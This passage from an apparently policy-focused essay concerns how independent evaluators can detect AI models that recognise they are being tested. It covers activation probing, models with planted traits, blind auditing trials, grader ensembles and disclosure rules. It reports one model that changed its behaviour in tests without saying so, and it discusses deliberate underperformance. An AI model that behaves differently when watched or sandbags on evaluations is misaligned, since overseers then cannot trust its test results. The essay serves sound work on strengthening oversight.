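Evaluators can also examine a model's activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, a problem that reading its activations avoids. Activations can also show that a model recognises a test when it doesn't say so, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos model, which adjusted its behaviour in tests without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need access to models' internals.

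With this access, an evaluator's errors would differ in kind from those of a developer who relied on transcripts. But if both train their detectors on the same examples, they may share a new blind spot, as with the lie detectors described earlier.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the model on protected hardware to safeguard developers' trade secrets. A standard interface would give evaluators the signals they need but not the weights. If every evaluator used that interface, a fault in it would affect them all, so the interface would need its own outside checks.

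### Testing the testers

Researchers can also use models with planted traits, suggested earlier as a way to rate evaluators, to measure how often a method fails. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains a model to recognise tests without saying so, which lets researchers check their detectors against a known answer.

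Such trials are harder when two teams compete. One team prepares a group of models, plants a trait in some of them and tries to make it difficult to find. The other team has to identify the models that have it. Evaluators who chose the traits themselves would be tempted to plant only those their methods can already detect.

Planted traits also make it possible to measure shared error directly, which is otherwise almost impossible because nobody knows for certain which traits a frontier model has. The developer and the evaluator could each examine the same 100 models with planted traits. If each misses 30 and their errors are independent, they should both miss about 9 of the same models. If the evaluator in effect repeats the developer's result half the time, that number should be about 20. With only 30 models, the expected numbers are 3 and 6, and chance could easily hide the difference.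 Preparing 100 large models would be expensive, so regulators might use smaller ones, though the results may not fully apply to frontier models.

Planted traits may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so a method that finds them all may still miss one that was not planted. Tests with planted traits can at least rule out methods that miss many of them.

### What an institution can require

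| Measure | Can an institution require it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods, disclosure and limits on equity | Yes | Whether evaluators think differently from developers |
| Different prompts, software and graders | Yes, if developers disclose their own | Whether the methods fail in different cases |
| Access to activations | Yes, with legal power or the developer's consent | Whether detectors work on new kinds of behaviour |
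| Tests based on real conversations | Yes, within privacy law | Rare and new dangers |
| Blind trials on models with planted traits | Yes, as a condition of accreditation | Whether natural traits are harder to find |
| A model that cannot recognise tests | No | – |

A requirement to use different methods could easily become a formality. An evaluator that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 as its grader would comply, but the two models might still make many of the same mistakes. The rule should instead require the evaluator to name a specific way the developer's test could have failed and to include a test that would detect that failure. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to define their own measures and criteria, and a regulator could protect that freedom in the terms of engagement.

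Using several models as graders is a less expensive option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a safety test, an evaluator could therefore have people read every transcript that at least one grader flagged, instead of following the majority. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts that no grader flagged. If 3% of those contain misconduct, someone who carefully reads 100 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

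Institutions can require developers to measure how often a model recognises tests, even though they can't order it not to. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar measurement. Beam's developer used another company's model to count how often Beam mentioned being tested, both during safety tests and in real use. The rates were about the same, except in jailbreak tests. A rule should require developers to publish such figures without setting a target, because a developer could meet a target by training its model to stop mentioning tests. For a similar reason, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers set minimum standards for keeping models' reasoning readable. Much of what evaluators know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading that reasoning.
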